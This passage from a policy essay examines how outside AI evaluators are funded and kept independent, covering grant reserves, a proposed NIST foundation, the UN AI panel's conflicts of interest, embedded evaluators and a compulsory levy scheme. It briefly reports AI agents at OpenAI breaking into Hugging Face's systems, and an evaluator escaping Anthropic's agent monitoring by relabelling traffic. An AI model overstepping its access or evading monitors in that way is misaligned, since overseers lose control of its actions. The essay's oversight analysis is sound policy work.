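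Developers may respond by refusing access to researchers who insist on the right to publish their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten those evaluators' independence. A grant fund is less exposed to this pressure because it can support work that needs no permission from developers, such as research on openly available models or on a company's public conduct.

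Some questions that developers would rather nobody asked, such as whether they kept their safety promises, may never appear in a call for proposals. A fund could therefore reserve a share of its money for them. Ten per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for six average projects. Such a reserve is the most direct defence against agenda capture, but its terms need careful wording. If the money were reserved for work that was "critical of developers", applicants would have a reason to promise negative findings. Eligibility should depend on the research question, so that a study would still qualify if it found that a company had kept all its promises.

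The fund might also receive too few good proposals to spend all its money without paying for weak research, though it could carry the unspent money over to the next year. More awkwardly, officials might treat the reserve as the only place for such questions and keep them out of the other 90 per cent.

### A foundation for NIST

A government can also put a foundation, a legally separate non-profit, between donors and its agency. Companies give to the foundation, so the agency's officials do not have to ask the firms they test for money. Congress has authorised such foundations to support the National Institutes of Health and three other federal bodies, as Senator Coons's office points out in arguing that NIST should have one.

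The proposal is the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act. Haley Stevens, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House version, *H.R. 2582* (2025), with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wanted a much larger budget for the American testing centre. Chris Coons introduced a companion bill in the Senate with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Both bills would direct NIST's head to establish a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement).

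According to PolicyRisk's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, the foundation's board would write bylaws that limit donors' control over their gifts. People with a conflict of interest would have to withdraw from decisions, and the foundation would publish an audited annual report listing its donors and any restrictions on their gifts. Congress's auditors would review the foundation within five years.

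The foundation's duty to list restrictions implies that donors may attach them to their gifts. Unless the board's bylaws forbid it, a developer could therefore earmark money for one kind of AI evaluation, as long as the foundation disclosed the terms. Congress.wiki lists among the bill's risks that donors could steer research priorities away from the public interest and that taxpayers might have to keep supporting the foundation. To address the second risk, the bill would require the foundation to plan how to support itself within five years. That could worsen the first risk by giving the foundation a reason to keep its largest donors happy.

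Supporters say the foundation would add to public money rather than replace it. The Quantum Insider's *EPIC Act Reintroduced to Establish NIST Foundation for Standards and Metrology* notes that NIST's budget fell by about 12 per cent in 2024, to $1.46 billion. A gift that is small relative to that budget could still make up a large share of a small unit's funding. If the foundation passed $5 million from developers to the American testing centre, on top of the centre's $10 million appropriation, developers would be supplying a third of the total.

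The House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* quotes one supporter, Eric Schmidt, who wants a non-profit to "rally philanthropists and private donors". Schmidt used to run Google, and his organisation Schmidt Sciences helps fund both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. The bill is meant to attract donors like him, and their gifts would need the clearest rules.

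The alcohol trial showed that rules about gifts can fail to cover what officials and donors say to each other beforehand. A NIST foundation would also need a ban on such conversations, or at least a public log of them.

Neither bill has made visible progress. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* lists only one action for the House version, its introduction on 1 April 2025, and Congress.wiki gives the same date for the last progress in the Senate. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

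### The UN looks for forty independent experts

All of these designs need people who understand AI and have no stake in the outcome. The United Nations had an unusually wide choice of candidates for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The panel assesses research and does not award grants, but choosing its members was much like choosing reviewers for a fund.

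Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the 40 members of the UN's AI panel would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". He meant that they serve in a personal capacity. According to the UN's *Panel Members*, one works for Google DeepMind, one for Meta, one for Microsoft, one for the software company Salesforce and one for the Russian bank Sberbank. At least five more have founded or run smaller companies. If a fund drew five reviewers at random from this panel, the chance of getting at least one of the five employees of large companies would be about 51 per cent.

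The dispute in September was about money rather than jobs. In the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are easy to find. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, founded LawZero, which has received support from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

According to the headline of Ahmed's article, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but the UN's published statements neither confirm nor contradict this. The UN's *FAQ*, which predates the dispute, requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. A member who declares such an interest has not admitted to bias. The UN also promises in the FAQ not to review the panel's findings, which protects the panel from UN officials but not from its members' donors.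 The panel is not known to have replied publicly to the allegation.

Four days before the article appeared, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's assessment of how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel blamed neglect of basic cyber security and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. This criticism counts against the idea that donors had bought leniency for OpenAI. It does not rule out influence in the other direction, since some of the philanthropists who invested in AI companies also pay for research on catastrophic risk and might welcome a severe warning.

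An event on the same day showed that it is hard to infer a motive from an opinion. When a journalist asked about a former Anthropic employee's prediction that AI could kill everyone, Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". That view suits her employer, but the journalist Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, also criticised apocalyptic talk, and Bengio asked for a calmer discussion, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported.

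The UN Scientific Panel on AI could answer much of the suspicion about it by disclosing more. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts, the conditions or its members' individual interests. They said this was not evidence of capture.

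The second revision of the draft resolution on the UN's AI panel (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. In a July revision (UN, 2025), governments made disclosure compulsory but weakened the rule by dropping those three words. The resolution left open how the panel would set its working rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member states decides the policy on conflicts of interest.

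The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and working groups that could each include up to three people with industry ties. A grant fund could similarly let a developer's engineer explain why a proposed test would fail, then ask the engineer to leave before the reviewers score it.

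## How could evaluators be paid without developers choosing them?

A grant panel can ask a developer's engineer to leave the room, because the panel controls the money. But an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer often pays the evaluator too.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations of frontier models usually happen because a developer invited or hired the evaluator. An invited evaluator may take no money from the developer but may still have to accept its limits on access and reporting. A hired evaluator also has a reason to please its client, as Gujarat's pollution auditors and the credit rating agencies did.

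### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised "embedded" evaluators, who would have much the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials.

In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The software watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it escaped monitoring altogether. An evaluator with only chat access to the finished model would have had little chance of finding this.

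The second trial was less satisfactory. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to stay permanently. A developer that decides case by case may invite them mainly when it expects a good result. They point out that inspectors already have a continuous presence in nuclear power stations, slaughterhouses and the largest banks in the United States. But those inspectors work for the government, and a power station can't replace a strict inspector with a friendlier one. Anthropic has also compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent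 chez Anthropic* reports that the company admitted the comparison was imperfect.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, about 20 times CAISI's appropriation and more than twice AISI's budget. The money is for developing the whole field of embedded evaluation, so it is not simply Faculty's fee.

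Anthropic pays Accenture directly but regards this as temporary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes it as saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture can also work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

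Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around its Claude models, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that evaluators should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

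Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Faculty may still write honest reports, and a consultancy with many government clients has a reputation to lose. But if an American official were buying the same tests, federal contracting rules would require the official to consider whether the other business impaired Faculty's objectivity, and no such official is involved here.

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, charities and public bodies including AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. AISI therefore helps fund an organisation that can examine Anthropic from the inside, although its money may not pay for that work. Anthropic still chose to let METR in. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties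 to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### The dispute over publishing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

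The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. This fear is reasonable, but evaluators may need commercially valuable information about how a company trains or monitors a model to judge the risk. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

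Ten days later, Anthropic published its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can insist on certain redactions, but evaluators can challenge these in public.
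- The third adds access like an employee's to the same publication rights.

METR is at the third level, with six staff inside Anthropic. They have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' design. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so without revealing what Anthropic removed.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the first level. Starting slowly with a new evaluator might be sensible, but Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish only after reading its opinion of Anthropic's work. In the earlier leniency inequality, better access would count as part of V, the value of future work. There is no evidence that SecureBio has softened any of its findings.

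The investigation at OpenAI better illustrates how this pressure works. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and the two organisations changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that, in making drafting and redaction decisions, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

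The evaluators acknowledge that OpenAI influenced the wording of the report and that concern about future access affected their judgement. This does not show that they hid a serious finding. METR takes no money from developers, so paying evaluators from another source would not have removed the pressure.

Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer sees each report first and can redact narrowly defined categories of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions, so the developer would find it harder to hide that it had withheld something important. The proposal also calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter.

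### A compulsory fee and an office to spend it

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed taking the choice of evaluator away from developers altogether. Their scheme relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. It would work like this:

1. **Developers pay a levy.** A law makes the payment compulsory and requires it in advance. The size of each bill reflects the expected work, including how many families of models a company has, how much they change and how complicated they are to assess.
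2. **A public or non-profit body licenses the IVOs.** It also checks the quality of their work, but carries out no evaluations itself.
3. **A fund administrator collects and spends the levy.** This office sits under the licensing body but has its own governance, in which neither developers nor IVOs take part. A publicly accountable body approves its fees and budget, and independent auditors check its accounts every year.
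4. **IVOs bid for each job.** Their bids set out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. An allocation committee oversees the choice. Its members serve fixed terms, declare their interests and withdraw from decisions in which they have a stake.
5. **Competence comes before price.** The administrator compares costs only among bids that are good enough on technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. If several qualify, it rotates the work or holds a further competition.
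6. **Payment follows the work.** The IVO receives money when it finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect and submits its final report. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

A developer could challenge the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. A reputation for strictness would not be grounds for a challenge. IVOs also could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

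Under these rules, a lenient report would do little to help an IVO win its next job. The fund administrator would not see the findings. This protects the administrator from pressure to reward a particular result, but it could also let an IVO collect its full fee for a careful plan followed by a half-hearted search. Kalkar and colleagues rely on the licensing body to catch this. It would examine a random sample of evaluations, along with important ones and those that drew credible complaints, and could make an IVO redo its analysis at its own expense.

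The public would learn less than under the system Charnock and colleagues want. The developer and the licensing body would receive the full report, as would the relevant regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. Companies that use the model would see the findings relevant to their own systems, and anyone settling a dispute would see the parts relevant to it. The public would get a short statement of the result, what the IVO had tested and the limits of the test, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. This would prevent a developer from hiding an evaluation entirely, but independent researchers could not check the reasoning and would have to trust the licensing body to do so.

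Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and Chowdhury is also chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC, an evaluation company. A compulsory levy would create business for organisations like theirs. They also want IVOs to examine everyday harms and companies that only use AI, which would create a much larger market than examining catastrophic risks at a few developers. These interests are a good reason to examine the proposal closely, but separating payment from the choice of evaluator would be useful whoever had suggested it.

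### Accountants, bankers and Meta

The levy has a precedent in American accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires those companies and securities dealers to pay an "accounting support fee" towards the board's costs, and they can face legal action if they refuse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, oversees the board.

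The PCAOB's fee pays for the overseer, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB therefore shows that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but it has not tested the more radical part of the proposal, in which a fund administrator would also choose the evaluators.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order an individual firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the expert. A government could use a similar power after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face without setting up a permanent fund. It would need a regulator with the power to order reviews, and rules on when to order them. If the developer chose the reviewer, the reviewer would again have an incentive to please the developer to get repeat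 business.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a version of this. If a developer disputed an IVO's technical findings, the administrator could appoint another IVO, or a group of them, to give a second opinion. The fund would pay for it from a reserve.

Meta set up an irrevocable trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta initially gave the trust $130 million and cannot take the money back if it dislikes one of the board's decisions. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before any contract ends early.

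Meta still has to add money to the trust from time to time, and a board that needs another payment next year might hesitate to annoy the only company that can make it. Developers could set up a shared trust without waiting for a law. If several donors each paid years ahead, the trust would depend less on any one of them. Anthropic has said it wants pooled funding.

### What if a developer leaves, or refuses to pay?

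Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts but give no amounts for them, so the figures below are invented to show how a levy might work.

| Account | What it pays for | Illustrative annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The evaluations themselves | $30m |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, second opinions and responses to incidents | $8m |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open grants for better methods, training and wider access to information | $6m |
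| Public reporting | Reports that combine findings from many evaluations | $2m |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, audits and appeals | $4m |

Neither developers nor the original evaluators could veto spending from the reserve. The account for shared methods is itself a research fund, so developers would have the same reasons to influence its agenda as they would any other research fund's.

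Suppose five developers pay the $50 million between them, in proportion to the work they create. Developer A, the largest, pays 40 per cent. It then stops building frontier models and leaves the scheme.

| Developer | Usual bill | Bill after A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20m | None |
| B | $12m | $15.2m |
| C | $8m | $10.1m |
| D | $6m | $7.6m |
| E | $4m | $5.1m |
| Total | $50m | $38m |

The fund loses A's $20 million but saves only the $12 million it was spending on tests of A's models. The other four accounts still cost $20 million. Each remaining developer therefore pays about 27 per cent more, although its own models need no more testing than before. The four might then lobby for a smaller budget. The administrator could spread the increase over several years if it had enough savings.

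It would be worse if A kept building models but disputed its bill. If A withheld the whole $20 million, the fund would still be $12 million short after spending its $8 million reserve. Evaluating A also costs $12 million, so the most obvious way to close the gap would be to stop testing A.

Even in a smaller dispute, where A paid $15 million and contested the rest, the reserve would have only $3 million left for incidents and repeat tests after covering the gap. Requiring companies to pay before they dispute a bill would avoid both problems, because the fund would have the money during the dispute and A could still win a refund. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require advance payment and to set the rules on unpaid bills and refunds beforehand.

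### What the laws provide

American states have begun to pass laws on independent evaluation, but none is known to have adopted this design. The table shows their status as of October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Must developers undergo evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A state department, which may select up to five IVOs for a pilot | No |
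| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Nobody specified, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | The Commerce Department | Yes, very large frontier developers every six months |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISSI | Yes, for frontier models every six months |

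Kalkar and colleagues' comparison does not cover who pays the evaluators or who may publish their findings. They also do not describe a levy, or an office that assigns evaluators, in any of the five measures. They want such an arrangement, so they would probably have mentioned it if any of the measures had included one.

Illinois imposes the firmest duty of the three states, but it appears to let the developer choose its auditor. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a large developer "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". A company that retains an auditor normally pays it too. The auditor must be financially independent of frontier developers, and the strength of that safeguard depends on whether it rules out large audit fees or only shares and other business. The audit checks compliance with the law's own requirements, so a developer might pass it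 without anyone running new tests on its models.

California's SB 813 governs who may call themselves an IVO. No developer has to hire one, and a company that wants an evaluation can presumably choose any state-approved IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could keep out unqualified evaluators without making the qualified ones less dependent on their clients.

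Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer, because verification can serve as evidence in their favour in a civil case. That benefit also gives a developer more reason to look for a lenient IVO if it can choose its own.

The federal draft would shield IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would prevent developers from silencing a critical evaluator by threatening an expensive lawsuit. But people harmed by a model also could not sue an evaluator that had carelessly approved it, so evaluators would risk less by being lenient. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, possibly including parts of the ones described above.

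The FRONTIER AI Act, like the bills for a NIST foundation, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The other federal measure is still a draft, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not specify how outside evaluation should work. So most frontier developers will probably go on choosing their own evaluators for at least the next year.

### Would a levy work in practice?

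An administrator may have too few evaluators to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. Rules against conflicts of interest could make it smaller. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If five developers each hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, that rule would require 30 evaluators who did nothing else.

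Kalkar et al. would use the fund's grants to train newcomers, let specialists bid together and introduce the requirements gradually. This is sensible but slow. In the meantime, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded with the developer could periodically review a team's findings, which would at least help catch an evaluator who had grown too close to the developer. They think it would be impractical to ban everyone with past ties to developers, and prefer disclosure and waiting periods.

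The levy would also leave developers in control of their buildings and computers, so they could still give an IVO with a guaranteed fee an outdated model or incomplete records. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitration authority make binding decisions about access, and would allow an IVO to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer could then no longer pass by withholding information. Both rules would need legal backing to work well.

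A developer might also give the assigned IVO only the legal minimum of access while giving more to a favourite evaluator. The favourite would know more, so its more flattering report might seem better informed. A law could prevent this by entitling the assigned IVO to any access the developer gives another evaluator.

Developers would certainly lobby over the fee, and might ask for faster tests in return, much as drug companies got deadlines in exchange for their review fees. If the fee depended on how much a model had changed, a developer could also save money by describing a new model as a minor update. Basing the fee on revenue or on the computing power used in training would weaken that incentive, although companies would then argue over how to define those terms.

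A developer may gain more from limiting what the tests cover than from paying less for them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one involving at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic may sincerely believe that governments should concentrate on the worst cases, and Congress can reject its draft. But if lawmakers adopted such a threshold, a fund could spend all its money honestly and still pay for few tests of lesser harms.

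Developers could try to influence a fund administrator. They now have to deal with many evaluators, donors and officials, but a single office would control most of the contracts. Under the proposal, developers could give technical advice on the administrator's requests for bids but could not vote on the awards. As with a call for grant proposals, that advice could shape every bid, so the administrator would need to publish it.

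Separating the administrator, the licensing body and the body that approves the budget gives some protection, because a developer would have to influence more than one of them to get a lenient evaluator and avoid a quality check. It gives less protection against a government that appoints the leaders of all three. Events at CAISSI in 2026 suggest that this is a serious risk in the United States, and the federal draft would make CAISSI the licensing body.

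Cost looks like a smaller obstacle, at least for the largest companies. The illustrative $50 million levy is a quarter of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in embedded evaluation each year. The bill would be a much greater burden for a small developer, and a flat fee could become the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler expected established firms to welcome. The sliding scale that Kalkar and colleagues propose would help, as would exempting companies that do not build frontier models.
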